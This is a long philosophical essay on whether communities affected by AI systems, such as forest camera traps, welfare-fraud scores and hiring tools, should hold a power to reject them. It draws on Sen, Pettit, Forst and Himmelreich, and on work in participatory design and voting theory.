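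Bondi and colleagues side with Sen and leave the choice of capabilities to community consensus. Sen, however, also wants people to look at their own practices from "a certain distance", with the help of outsiders' views, because local opinion can be parochial. He adds that what people dismiss as foreign criticism often matches the criticism of dissenters at home. Sen's view is compatible with PACT, because outsiders can argue with residents without taking the decision away from them, but it rules out deliberation among residents alone.

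In practice Sen and Nussbaum are closer than this suggests. Nussbaum says that her list is open to revision and leaves the details to citizens and their legislatures. Residents could treat the list as a minimum and decide everything above it, so that a majority of men could not vote away women's bodily integrity. Bondi and colleagues accept something like this when they say that no one should lose basic entitlements for the sake of overall welfare. But if a village council turned down an AI tool that offered local women their only access to maternal care, Nussbaum's list would also be a reason to overrule the council. Anyone who accepts such a minimum has to give up the idea that the community is always the final judge of its members' good.

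### Effects that residents cannot foresee

Residents know their forest but may know very little about the software. They could hardly guess from looking at a camera on a tree what it can do or how officials use its photos. The Pioneer reports that Rajasthan's cameras can capture activity within eight kilometres and identify individual people and vehicles. At Similipal, according to WebJosh, officials have raided houses based on photo identification.

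One reply is that engineers can explain what the cameras record and who will see it, and residents can then judge how that would affect their lives, much as jurors decide a case after hearing a forensic scientist. This solves much of the problem, though somebody has to make sure that the engineers are frank. It doesn't help with effects that neither side can foresee alone. At Corbett, the engineers would have had no reason to think about the women's singing, nor the women to mention it.

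Simlai said that "nobody could have realised" that cameras for monitoring mammals would do such harm to women's mental health. If he is right, the residents could not have predicted the harm either, and the women learned of it by living with the cameras. Some local knowledge therefore comes too late for a decision made before installation. Bondi and colleagues recommend introducing systems in small stages and asking the community to evaluate them throughout. The same reasoning suggests that a power to reject should include the power to remove a system already running.

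### From a verdict to a veto

The claim that people aren't judging if they can't say no holds as long as it is clear what they are judging. A panel that ranks three camera designs has judged the designs, but not whether the reserve needs cameras. To judge whether cameras are needed, residents would also have to hear about alternatives. The Corbett researchers suggest that less invasive methods, such as surveys, might give conservationists the information they need.

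But the residents' judgment doesn't have to be binding. The forest department could ask them for a full assessment, publish their conclusion that the cameras were unnecessary, and install the cameras anyway, much as Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare pilot after its Participation Council told it to stop. If residents are the best judges of their own good, this would probably be a mistake. The argument doesn't show that overruling them would also violate their rights, and it gives the department no reason to defer to them when somebody else is the better judge.

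Sen gives an example that separates the two complaints. Natasha has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay in, she loses an opportunity she values. If they order her to go out, she gets what she would have chosen, like the families whose vote the agency predicted, but the order still violates her freedom. Sen calls these the opportunity and process aspects of freedom, and he says that capabilities can't deal adequately with the process aspect. A capabilities assessment can therefore show that cameras would make the women's lives worse, but showing that the women have the right to decide takes a further argument.

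Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. That makes participation part of a good life and not just a way to get better cameras. But a vote in state elections might satisfy this requirement, and the residents of a few villages would be a tiny minority of the voters, so the list may not support a right for them to reject the cameras.

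Nussbaum believes that her list is justified everywhere, but she also holds that outsiders should normally try to persuade a state that rejects it, not force it to comply. On this view, people can be entitled to make a decision even when others have better judgment. A defender of the villagers' veto could say the same of the villagers. The defender would then not need to prove that the villagers know best, but would have to explain what gives them the right to decide.

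## The argument from unaccountable power, and the case against it

Villagers near a tiger reserve might claim the right to turn down cameras even if the forest department understood their interests better than they did. To defend that claim, they have to explain what is wrong with power that other people use well. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss one answer, from the debate about whether affected stakeholders or ethics experts should decide which values an AI system follows. On this view, deciding without the stakeholders would be illegitimate authority or coercion, whoever has the better judgment.

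### Power that depends on goodwill

The best-known account of what is wrong with such power is Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit says people suffer *domination* when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master, for example, still has to keep the master in a good mood. Maas and Moreno Inglés use the example of a benevolent dictator, who treats people well today but gives them no guarantee for tomorrow. Following Pettit, they say the wrong is the lack of a guarantee, because it leaves people open to abuse.

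Maas and Moreno Inglés think that developers and the organisations that deploy AI have this kind of power. A decision-support system affects who receives benefits, and a recommender system affects what people see. Developers build their own values into these systems, so the power is partly theirs. They also decide whether to hold a workshop, whom to invite and which suggestions to take seriously, and the people affected can't force them to invite anyone or use a suggestion. Even if developers are conscientious and follow most of the advice, participants have a say only as long as developers allow it.

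Voluntary ethics guidelines have the same weakness. European law is little better. According to the AI Act's recitals, which explain its purposes, providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" and deployers "could" do so where appropriate.

If developers can build a system regardless of what participants think of it, participants can influence only the details that developers leave open. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore make refusal a condition of real control.

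The argument from unaccountable power explains how people can have a complaint about a consultation that was sincere and produced a good system. But it doesn't show that letting them reject the system is the only remedy. A law that caps rent increases limits a landlord's arbitrary power over the rent without giving tenants a veto over the landlord's plans. Similarly, a strict statute on what agencies may score, enforced by an inspector, would remove much of an agency's arbitrary power without any workshops. The case for participation therefore depends on how much discretion the law leaves to developers. At present it leaves a great deal, but legislators could change that.

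### Would the proposed remedies let anyone refuse?

Maas and Moreno Inglés propose that the law require an independent person or body, trained in stakeholder inclusion, to take part in the design process. This party would suggest whom to include and check that the developers considered what people told them. They don't want the law to list which stakeholders a developer must invite, because the right list differs even between two hospitals in one country. Under this proposal, an agency could no longer hand-pick a dozen friendly parents, but it could still build the score even if every parent objected.

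Developers would also have to disclose the input they received and show how they used it, and participants could contest this. A participant whose input was "don't build it" would in effect be able to reject the system if the independent party could uphold their complaint and halt the project, but would get only an explanation if the agency just had to say why it disagreed. Maas and Moreno Inglés ask for an independent check but don't say that the checker could stop a project.

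Their other proposals concern ownership. Workers or several groups of stakeholders could own a platform together as a cooperative. Under the political theorist James Muldoon's "platform socialism", associations would own digital assets at the smallest workable scale, from local to global. Owners can decide not to build something, so this remedy includes a power to reject, but only for them. Drivers whose cooperative owned the app that assigned their rides could switch off an algorithm they disliked. But parents given a risk score by a child welfare agency would be no better off if the agency had bought the score from a cooperative of programmers instead of a corporation.

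So refusal is missing from their legal remedies and comes with their economic ones only for some people. They call the proposals preliminary.

### Contesting a system and vetoing it

To protect people from domination, Pettit asked that they be able to contest what the powerful do, not that they have a veto. If governing required everyone's actual consent, there would be no government. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* describes contestation as citizens being able to challenge decisions they think fail to serve the public interest, through institutions such as courts and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies.

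A court challenge can end a system. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from different agencies to find people who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The residents it might have flagged had no veto, but they benefited from a court process that the government did not control and that could rule against the whole system.

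People who hold a veto need not give reasons for using it. That makes the veto more reliable for them, but it also lets them block a project on a whim, even when other people have a lot at stake in it. Anyone who objects to arbitrary power in general has to worry about this too. Non-domination therefore seems to require that affected people can start a process that may end the system, and that someone independent of the developer judges the case. An ombudsman who could only recommend changes to a score would not be enough, because the agency could ignore the recommendation.

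### Consent when nobody can refuse

Medical researchers tell patients about a study and then ask for permission. In *Informed Refusal* (2016), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin observed that informed consent is usually understood as linking information to agreement, and asked how it might also be linked to refusal. She studied "biodefectors", people who try to resist being drafted into scientific and technical projects. A patient's signature on a consent form doesn't authorise a clinic to take their blood if the clinic would have taken it whatever they said.

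People often consent to AI systems because they have little choice. A benefits claimant may tick a box agreeing to automated checks because the website won't accept the form otherwise. Even an invitation to take part in design can be hard to decline. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, point out that people may not feel free to say no to an office that controls important parts of their lives. They may also fear that if they stay away, nobody will consider people like them and the system will do harm.

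But a patient who refuses to join a study doesn't stop it. By analogy, a claimant who refuses the fraud score should get an ordinary review from a caseworker, with no penalty. This individual exit is much less than a power to stop the score, and it doesn't work for every system. A camera on a forest path photographs everyone who passes, so the women can only refuse it together, as a whole people can under the right to free, prior and informed consent in Indigenous rights law.

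Lack of consent also doesn't show that a system is wrong. Governments collect income tax from people who never agreed to it and justify it on other grounds. An agency that would not have accepted a refusal may be able to justify its score too, but it can't cite parents' attendance at a workshop as their consent. Benjamin goes further and defends a bioethics based on justice, in which refusal has political value and is also a source of knowledge. That fits the child welfare workshops, where participants who wanted no score told the researchers something they would have missed with a survey about variables. This is a good reason to ask people whether they would refuse a system, but it doesn't yet show that their answer should be binding.

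### Reasonable objections and actual refusals

In *The Right to Justification*, the philosopher Rainer Forst argues that people owe reasons to anyone they subject to a rule. These reasons must be reciprocal, so nobody may claim a privilege they would deny to others or simply assume that others share their values. They must also be general, answering the objections of everyone affected. If a rule can't be justified by such reasons, anyone subject to it has a kind of moral veto.

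T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) proposes a related test, under which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time and doesn't add up small gains. In the tiger example, tiny gains to thousands of distant people outweighed the women's much larger losses. Under this test, none of those thousands has a complaint as serious as any one of the women's.

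Both philosophers ask whether an objection is sound, and people can say no without having a sound objection. Suppose one benefits claimant objects to a fraud score because the city scores people on welfare but not firms that receive subsidies. If the city's only reason for the difference is that claimants are easier to check, the city fails the test of reciprocity, even if every other claimant accepts the score. Another claimant may object just as firmly because she is hiding income, but she couldn't accept a rule that let everyone else hide theirs. Conversely, women who have given up expecting privacy may accept cameras that they could reasonably reject.

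Forst's moral veto is therefore a standard for judging a system, and either a community with a real veto or an official might apply it well or badly. A conscientious civil servant could try to carry out Scanlon's test alone, by imagining what each claimant might say. But if the agency that builds the score also decides which objections are reasonable, claimants again depend on its goodwill. Forst would not accept that arrangement, because he thinks people have a right to take part in the exchange of reasons, not just to receive a justification that somebody else has worked out. In institutional terms, this is close to the hearing before somebody independent that Pettit wanted, but the agency must also answer the objection that there should be no score.

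### Himmelreich's five objections

All of this assumes that AI needs democratic justification. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) disputes that assumption and raises five objections to the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

- *Weak grounds.* AI doesn't create the need for legitimation that would justify broad participation.
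- *Redundancy.* Participation would overlap with governance structures that already exist.
- *Cost.* Participation takes a lot of resources, and this leads to injustice. The most marginalised people have the least time, money and freedom to organise, so the process is likely to favour others.
- *Moral myopia.* Popular decisions have moral blind spots and create moral problems of their own. Parents voting on a family risk score, for example, might neglect the interests of children, who have no vote.
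- *The wrong remedy.* People call for democracy because of injustices such as discriminatory hiring software, but democracy is not the right response to these in theory or in practice.

Himmelreich concludes that governments should make the administrative and executive side of collective decision-making more democratic, instead of involving more people in more decisions. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim argue for an approach to AI governance focused on injustice.

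The objection about weak grounds matters most for a power to reject. Participation takes money and time and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. As Maas and Moreno Inglés report the argument, three things could provide one: coercion, as when a state makes people pay taxes; pervasive impact on people's lives; and involvement in a system of cooperation, where people produce something together and need fair terms for it. Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these. Courts and benefits offices already coerce people, and their software creates no new form of coercion. Any pervasive impact comes from the social structures around the software, and AI doesn't create or extend systems of cooperation.

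### Does AI coerce anyone?

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense. Hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work, so people in modern societies can't avoid being subject to it. They concede that Himmelreich may be right that a single application, considered alone, involves no new coercion.

One problem with this reply is that people can't avoid electricity or accounting software either, and few would say that an accounting program coerces them. The concession is also more damaging than it looks, because a power to reject applies to single applications. Parents want a say over one county's risk score, not a vote on AI as a whole, and Maas and Moreno Inglés are prepared to agree with their opponent about single applications like this one.

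A better reply is that the coercion doesn't have to be new. Benefits investigators could demand bank statements before fraud scores existed, but a score changes who has to produce them. A legislature that authorised investigations has not necessarily approved this way of choosing whom to investigate. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities which found that civil servants often develop such systems without a policy decision by the government. In these cases, officials coerce people using a system that lacks democratic approval. Himmelreich could agree, however, and say that elected politicians should supervise their officials properly.

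On pervasive impact, Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that nobody can separate a system from its social setting, because developers' decisions, such as how to define a "fair" result, become part of how society works. But if so, the argument supports democratic control of the benefits office as much as of its software. Wielinga and Buijsman answer more precisely that social media networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms, so in these cases the impact can't belong to an older institution. This refutes the claim that AI never has pervasive impact of its own, but it covers little beyond large platforms.

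Neither paper answers the point about cooperation. Wielinga and Buijsman don't need to, because they read each of the three conditions as sufficient by itself. Maas and Moreno Inglés could reply by drawing on their discussion of the AI industry, which mentions the workers who train models and the data that companies extract. A language model built from millions of people's writing looks something like a joint product. But while its contributors may be owed payment or fair terms, it would take more argument to show that they have a right to stop it.

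### Justice as non-domination

Wielinga and Buijsman also make a positive argument, taken from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young defined domination as institutional conditions that prevent people from determining their actions or the conditions of their actions. It exists when others can set those conditions and the people concerned have no comparable power in return. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that recruitment tools, credit scores and fraud detection systems partly set the conditions of people's actions, so the people affected need a share in governing these systems, through representatives whose views get due weight.

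Young's definition leads to participation more directly than Pettit's does. Rent control might satisfy Pettit, but Young wanted the tenants to help make the rules. Her definition doesn't automatically lead to a veto, though. Wielinga and Buijsman say that a system would not dominate people if a democratically elected government had ordered it, but that it might still be oppressive, for instance by reinforcing stereotypes or because nobody listened to some of the groups it affected. Their remedy is to give those groups a voice that decision-makers take seriously. Young went further and proposed giving oppressed groups a veto over policies that directly affect them, such as reproductive rights for women and land use on Indian reservations. Wielinga and Buijsman don't take up that proposal, although it is the part of Young's theory closest to a power to reject.

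Wielinga and Buijsman support their case with psychological research on how people judge procedures. In an experiment by Lee and co-authors, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not think it fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. The result suggests that people can value the power to overrule a system even if they hardly ever use that power. As Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, the participants may instead have tried some alternatives and found that the algorithm's division was already the best. The experiment also measured whether people found a procedure fair, not whether anyone had the right to impose it.

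### The remaining objections

Wielinga and Buijsman answer the charge of redundancy by imagining a law that allows generative AI only if it watermarks its output. Passing that law would not mean voters had decided that companies may replace translators with watermarked software. The example shows that a general AI law leaves many important choices open, but not that each one needs a further democratic decision, since legislators often leave choices to companies and customers on purpose. Wielinga and Buijsman limit their claim to choices with a dominating influence on people's lives, so their reply depends on whether their account of domination is sound.

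Expense and burden are weaker objections to a power to reject than to participation in general. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* shares Himmelreich's worry that broad participation would be expensive and burdensome. It therefore favours indirect democratic oversight, but adds that AI could make it easier for people to contest decisions and deliberate together. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups rather than everybody. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants and concentrate on governance, because design work takes more effort from participants and tends to benefit the developer. Deciding whether to have a system at all is the kind of governance they have in mind, and it takes less time than a series of design workshops. Payment doesn't solve the whole problem because, as they admit, some people on unemployment benefits are unable to do any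 work, including this.

The remaining charges, moral myopia and the wrong remedy, depend partly on what "democracy" means. Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, replies that Himmelreich relies mainly on two thin conceptions of democracy, as electoral competition between parties and as a fair way of counting preferences. A majority can vote for an unjust system. Lin suggests randomly selected juries that hear evidence and deliberate before they decide, and cites studies in which deliberation helped people overcome their biases. British health researchers convened two such juries in 2019 to consider how to weigh an AI system's accuracy against how well people can explain its decisions. Lin doesn't assume that juries settle the matter. Somebody still chooses the jury's question, and a government may follow its recommendations only when they suit it.

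Deliberation is a fair answer to the charge of myopia, although it only makes blind spots less likely. In response to the objection that participation is the wrong remedy for injustice, Wielinga and Buijsman say that a process with effective representation for oppressed groups would probably reduce injustice, but they accept that other methods might reduce it more. A veto for the affected community partly avoids this objection because it protects a minority from the majority that Himmelreich distrusts, but it doesn't protect a minority within the community.

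In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to sceptics more generally. They argue that eight common arguments against democratising AI seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have drawbacks, but caution against dismissing it too early. Himmelreich, who wrote that the question is less whether to democratise AI than how, could agree with that. Refuting bad objections to democracy also doesn't establish that affected people may refuse a system. Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim came closer to supporting refusal in a 2020 essay, where they called for the public to be included in decisions about "whether and how AI will be deployed". But the public is much larger than an affected community, and it might vote for a score that all the families being scored oppose.

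### A fraud score, a hiring tool and a chatbot

A welfare-fraud score is the best case for the critics of unaccountable power. Officials can stop the payments a claimant lives on, and the claimant can't go to a competing benefits office. If civil servants introduce the score on their own authority, claimants are dominated in both Pettit's sense and Young's. Wielinga and Buijsman hold that a vote by elected councillors would end the domination, but claimants are a small minority of voters, so Pettit's reasons for wanting a right to contest the score still apply. These arguments strongly support a challenge that can end the use of the score. They support a veto for claimants less strongly, because benefit-fraud policy also concerns the taxpayers who fund the benefits and is not obviously like the policies for which Young proposed a veto.

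The power of a hiring tool's developer depends on how many employers use the tool. If one firm screens applications with software, people can apply elsewhere, and Himmelreich can fairly say that employers have always screened applicants. If most firms in a trade buy the same tool, its developer's choices may keep someone from finding work anywhere in that trade, which no single prejudiced manager could do. The developer then has considerable power over applicants, and they have none in return. But applicants are scattered and change from month to month, so it is hard to see who would exercise a veto for them. Laws against discrimination and a right to have a person review a rejection would deal with much of the problem. If employers throughout the trade kept using a tool that failed such reviews, applicants would also need a way to have it withdrawn.

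Himmelreich's case is strongest for an optional chatbot, because people who don't like it can make an informed refusal and lose nothing by it. If Maas and Moreno Inglés's broad sense of coercion gave everyone a claim to stop such a product because AI in general is hard to avoid, it would justify too much. But if a benefits office closes its telephone line and makes the chatbot the only way to report a change of income, claimants can no longer decline it, and they have the same complaint about it as about the fraud score.

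A chatbot can also affect people who never use it, such as the teachers whose homework assignments ChatGPT disrupted, or Wielinga and Buijsman's translators. They had no say in something that changed their working lives, so Young's definition may cover them. Pettit's probably doesn't, because a company that wins a translator's customers with a cheaper service harms the translator without gaining the power to interfere in their life at will. The translator could reasonably ask for compensation or retraining, but would need a different argument to justify a right to switch the chatbot off.

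## What counts as a power to reject

A *power to reject* is any recognised ability of stakeholders to stop others from building, buying, deploying or keeping a system. For example, a translator might have the right to switch off a chatbot, or a parent the right to stop a family risk score. The ability is recognised if a law, a contract or an agreed rule gives the refusal its effect, so people don't have to rely on the developer's goodwill or on making enough trouble. If the power is a veto, a refusal is final unless the people who hold the veto change their minds.

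### Four features

Two agencies could each promise parents a power to reject an AI system and mean very different things. The differences are in who holds the power, when it applies, how binding a rejection is, and what happens if nobody responds.

One person can hold the power to reject a system that mainly concerns that person. If an elderly woman who lives alone refuses a fall sensor in her flat, it isn't installed. A risk score covers thousands of families, so the power has to belong to the group, which might vote, or to a body that represents it, such as an elected parents' council. A council has time to learn about the software, but it may accept a system that most parents would reject.

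*When it applies.* People could stop a project while the agency is defining the problem, when it buys a product, during a pilot, at deployment, or when the contract comes up for renewal. Parents who join at the start can argue, before any money is spent on software, that investigators miss children in danger because they have too many cases. By the time of purchase, the agency has usually decided that it wants a product. *The urban right to AI* therefore argues that participation in city projects must cover commissioning and procurement as well as feedback after deployment. But people who decide early lack evidence that only a pilot can supply, such as the women's quieter singing near the cameras at Corbett. Parents who can use their power only once must choose between deciding before the agency spends money and waiting for better information.

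Powers to reject vary in strength. The weakest requires the agency to publish an answer to an objection, which by itself stops nothing. A power to delay is stronger, especially if the agency's grant expires at the end of the year. A veto is stronger still, though its rules may limit the grounds for using it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI research that could have military uses. Specified dangers, such as a credible risk of military use or a breach of international law, would trigger the veto. The proposal also includes collective decisions, appeals and protection against retaliation. Listing the grounds makes it harder to block a project on a whim, but a parents' council with a similar list could reject a risk score only if it was unlawful or met another listed ground, and pointlessness would not be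 one.

Sahoo and colleagues include a small mathematical model of why ethics rules fail without a veto. It divides responsibility equally among the organisations in a chain and gives each link between them a 95% chance of holding. With six organisations, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13%. The model assumes that a veto raises this share to 100%, so it illustrates how responsibility can get lost but is not evidence that organisations would obey a veto.

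The strength of a power to reject depends partly on what happens if nobody speaks. Suppose the parents' council can't assemble enough members before the deadline. If the agency may then go ahead, and it wants its score, it gains from setting a short deadline and sending a dull letter. If it has to wait for approval, it must find parents to take part, but a useful system, such as an alert that warns villagers about tigers, might fail under the same rule because too few people came to a meeting.

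Three arrangements from earlier sections look like this when sorted by the four features.

| Arrangement | Who | When | Force of a no | If nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | A 15-member advisory body | During development, before the pilot | Advice | The city proceeds |
| Model Cities in Philadelphia | Community leaders with five of eleven committee seats | Before a plan goes to the city council | Delay until the two sides settle their differences | The plan waits |
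| PACT | Community representatives | At any time in the partnership | Binding, but only on the researchers | The project continues |

Amsterdam's council had no power to reject, while the other two arrangements include a limited one.

### Opting out, appealing and protesting

Opting out leaves the system running for everyone else, and sometimes it doesn't remove even the person who opts out. *Data Leverage* (2020) cites research in which only a minority of people who had deleted an app also tried to close their accounts or remove their data. The rest thought they had left, but their profiles or data remained.

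The power to appeal a decision is similarly narrow. A benefits claimant who proves that a fraud score was wrong about her gets her payments back, but the system goes on flagging other people. She has a broader power if she can challenge the law that authorises the scoring, as the groups that sued over SyRI did.

Researchers who study how people use computers often mean something else by "refusal". In *Towards Designing for Resilience*, Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi (2026) define it as choosing not to use a technology, or using it selectively, because it doesn't suit one's goals, values or constraints. They introduced BizChat, an AI tool for writing business plans, in workshops at a feminist makerspace in Pittsburgh, and 30 entrepreneurs used it. Anyone who disliked BizChat's drafts could write their own plan. Parents can't refuse a risk score this way, because caseworkers are the ones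 who use it.

In machine learning, "reject" can also mean that a system sets aside its own low-confidence outputs and passes those cases to a person, while the system stays in use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses both this kind of rejection and reasons for not using AI at all.

Protest can stop a system completely. After families objected, Boston dropped a plan to set school starting times with software that was meant to reduce racial disparities, as Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) recount in *WeBuildAI*. The families had no recognised power to reject the software, so their success depended on officials giving way. Users can sabotage a system without officials' agreement. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists several ways users push back against AI, including prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to make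 it misbehave, and jailbreaks, which get round its safeguards. A developer can respond to these by improving its security, whereas a veto would require it to stop. Protest can still win people a recognised power, as it did in nearly all the Model Cities that shared power.

### Putting "no system" on the ballot

Even people with a binding vote can't reject a system if the ballot lists only designs. Suppose 100 people vote on a ballot that lists design A, design B and no system (N). Their preferences are as follows.

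| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | N | A | B |
| 35 | A | B | N |
| 10 | B | A | N |

If the agency asks only about A and B, the 55 people who want no system choose A because they prefer it to B. The 35 also choose A, so it wins by 90 to 10, and the agency can truthfully report that 90% of participants preferred it. A press officer will probably shorten this to "90% support", even though 55 of those 90 people would rather have no system. If N is on the ballot, it beats each of A and B by 55 to 45.

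Delgado and colleagues note that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate options that others have defined. Pseudo-participation also affects the official record. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about three American public systems, including the risk score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016. The county's published FAQ mentions six community meetings about the project but not what people said there. Another document reports a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data about families, in which presenters replied that it used only data the county already had.

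Other researchers had found that affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of risk. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered this objection, even to dismiss it. They call objections to a system's premise, rather than to one of its features, *foundational dissent*, and argue that official categories of feedback filter it out. The documents can't show whether anybody raised the objection at the meetings. But if the county had asked people to choose between a score and no score, it would have had to record how many wanted no score.

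### Ranking schools in San Francisco

Even a very long list of options can exclude people's main concern. In San Francisco, families could rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm assigned places according to their rankings as far as each school's capacity allowed. The district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018 its board had voted to redesign the system because many families were unhappy and schools remained segregated.

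Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents and studied the district's policy documents for *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, which disputes three assumptions behind such systems.

- *People have fixed preferences over the options.* Parents formed theirs through school tours and conversations with other parents, which took a lot of time. White, better-off parents said that their friends strongly favoured a few schools, and these often had more white, better-off pupils.
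- *The rankings express everything that matters.* A family without a car might leave out a good school because no bus went there. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in poorly funded neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities. No ranking of existing schools could express that.
- *Combining the rankings gives the best result for the group.* Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

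Robertson and Salehi borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *voice* (speaking up for change), *exit* (leaving), and *loyalty* (waiting for things to improve). Ranking schools gives families a little voice, though they can't explain their choices. Only richer families can exit to private schools, and everyone else is left with loyalty.

Robertson and Salehi recommend letting families weigh factors such as distance, comment on the algorithm's rules, and deliberate together. Families could do all this and still be unable to vote the algorithm out. The elected board voted it out, apparently influenced by complaints families had made outside the ranking form. Robertson and Salehi accept that preferences can be useful when participants have fairly equal power, and cite Lee and colleagues' project as support.

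### Shaping an algorithm that was coming anyway

Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff matched donors with recipients by hand, sometimes handling over 100 donations each in a day, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm to reduce this work and spread the food more evenly, but it hadn't settled how to balance recipients' need against the distance volunteers had to drive.

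Over a year, 23 donors, volunteers, staff and employees of recipient organisations helped to set that balance. They trained voting models or wrote scoring rules, and the system combined the resulting rankings of the organisations for each donation. Lee and colleagues tested it on 1,760 past donations. Inequality fell from 68 to 42 on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means one organisation gets everything. The median trip shortened slightly, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

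The participants had real influence over the algorithm but no say in whether the charity would use one. That may not have mattered much here, because a member of staff still made each final match, and volunteers who disliked the system could stop driving. The people who ate the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that they generally did not know how the service worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

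The same voting arrangements would be more troubling if they decided whether to have a system at all. The charity's three participating employees held 46% of the votes, so if they had all wanted an algorithm, opponents would have needed more than 50 of the remaining 54 percentage points to defeat it.

The counting rule would also affect the result. Lee and colleagues used the Borda rule, which with three options gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. In the vote on A, B and N, A gets 55 points from the people who put it second to N, 70 from its own supporters and 10 from B's, for a total of 135. N gets 110 and B gets 55, so A wins although a majority put N first.

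With only A and N on the ballot, N would win under the same rule by 55 points to 45. Adding B gives A another 90 points, because 90 people prefer A to B, but gives N only 55 more. An agency could therefore defeat N by adding a design that hardly anyone likes. Lee and colleagues think it would be nearly impossible for participants to manipulate their system, since each model votes on many unpredictable donations, but this doesn't rule out manipulation by whoever draws up the options. The Borda rule is reasonable for choosing among hundreds of food pantries, where a widely acceptable choice is a good one. If people are to have a power to reject, it is safer to let them choose the best design and then vote separately on whether to build it.

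### Refusal as a result of design

Research papers on how people use computers often end with "implications for design", meaning advice on what to build. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Baumer and Silberman (2011) argued that researchers should value "the implication not to design" just as much, and offered three questions for recognising when to build nothing.

- *Would a low-tech or no-tech approach work equally well?* Someone had suggested using temperature sensors to find the warm parts of a garden, where tomatoes grow best. Gardeners have made such decisions for hundreds of years, and neighbours can advise each other. Sensors also break and may contain toxic chemicals.
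- *Would the technology do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve?* Churchgoers considered a design for a handheld device for taking notes during services, and worried that it would disturb their "inner stillness".
- *Does it solve a problem that suits a computer in place of the real one?* A carbon calculator can tell a driver that a hybrid car has lower emissions than a petrol one. It ignores the disposal of the battery, and it doesn't suggest a bicycle or notice that there are no buses nearby.

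Applying these questions to a family risk score quickly leads to objections that parents and caseworkers have made. Some of them proposed giving money directly to families, which might be a good no-tech approach. The recorded event the score predicts may also be a computable substitute for the real problem.

One of Baumer and Silberman's recommendations is "Don't Stop Building". They also suggested studying what happens when people remove a technology, which they called "extravention". Such studies would help a community decide whether to renew a contract. But designers are the ones who ask the three questions, and their company can ignore their answers.

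Later writers gave more of this role to the people affected. *Participatory AI* (2025), which draws on the Scandinavian tradition of workplace design, counts the capacity to "revise or refuse technologies" as part of a community's empowerment. In *Data Refusal From Below*, Zong and Matias treat refusal as an act of design, in which people work out new ways to say no to systems that collect their data. They compare refusals by autonomy, time (whether a refusal responds to past harm or prevents future harm), power (how much change it makes possible) and cost. Time and power overlap with the questions of when a power to reject applies and what force it has.

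The penalties that people suffer for refusing are easier to overlook. Parents may not dare to use even a binding veto against a risk score if they fear that caseworkers will then look harder at their families. A secret ballot would help, as would the protection against retaliation that Sahoo and colleagues recommend.

Gautam (2024) worries in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* that people may not think of refusing at all. Gautam adapts the term "AI Realism" from the critic Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense that capitalism has no alternative. Under AI Realism, people come to see AI as inevitable, and workshops on designing it can strengthen that belief even when the participants are critical of existing systems. Gautam therefore wants participants to develop non-AI alternatives as well. They might fill in a "labor accountability card" that records how many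 people labelled the data for a proposed system, for how long and in what conditions.

Gautam says that exploring alternatives need not end in refusal, because it can also reveal where AI is really needed. But it takes up participants' time. Gautam's argument is also about AI as large corporations promote it, so it applies less well to a small model that a community builds for itself. Its most useful lesson for the ballot is that N has to name a definite alternative. "No score, and the money goes to families" and "no score, and caseworkers carry on as before" are different proposals, and someone might prefer A to one but not to the other.

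### Exceptions, single vendors and signed contracts

A veto can survive an emergency exception. Suppose a parents' council has rejected a risk score, but the agency may still use it in an emergency. If a judge has to declare the emergency and the permission expires after 30 days, the council still has a veto the rest of the time. But the council's rejection is little more than advice if the agency can decide what counts as an emergency and renew its own permission, as some surveillance laws come close to allowing.

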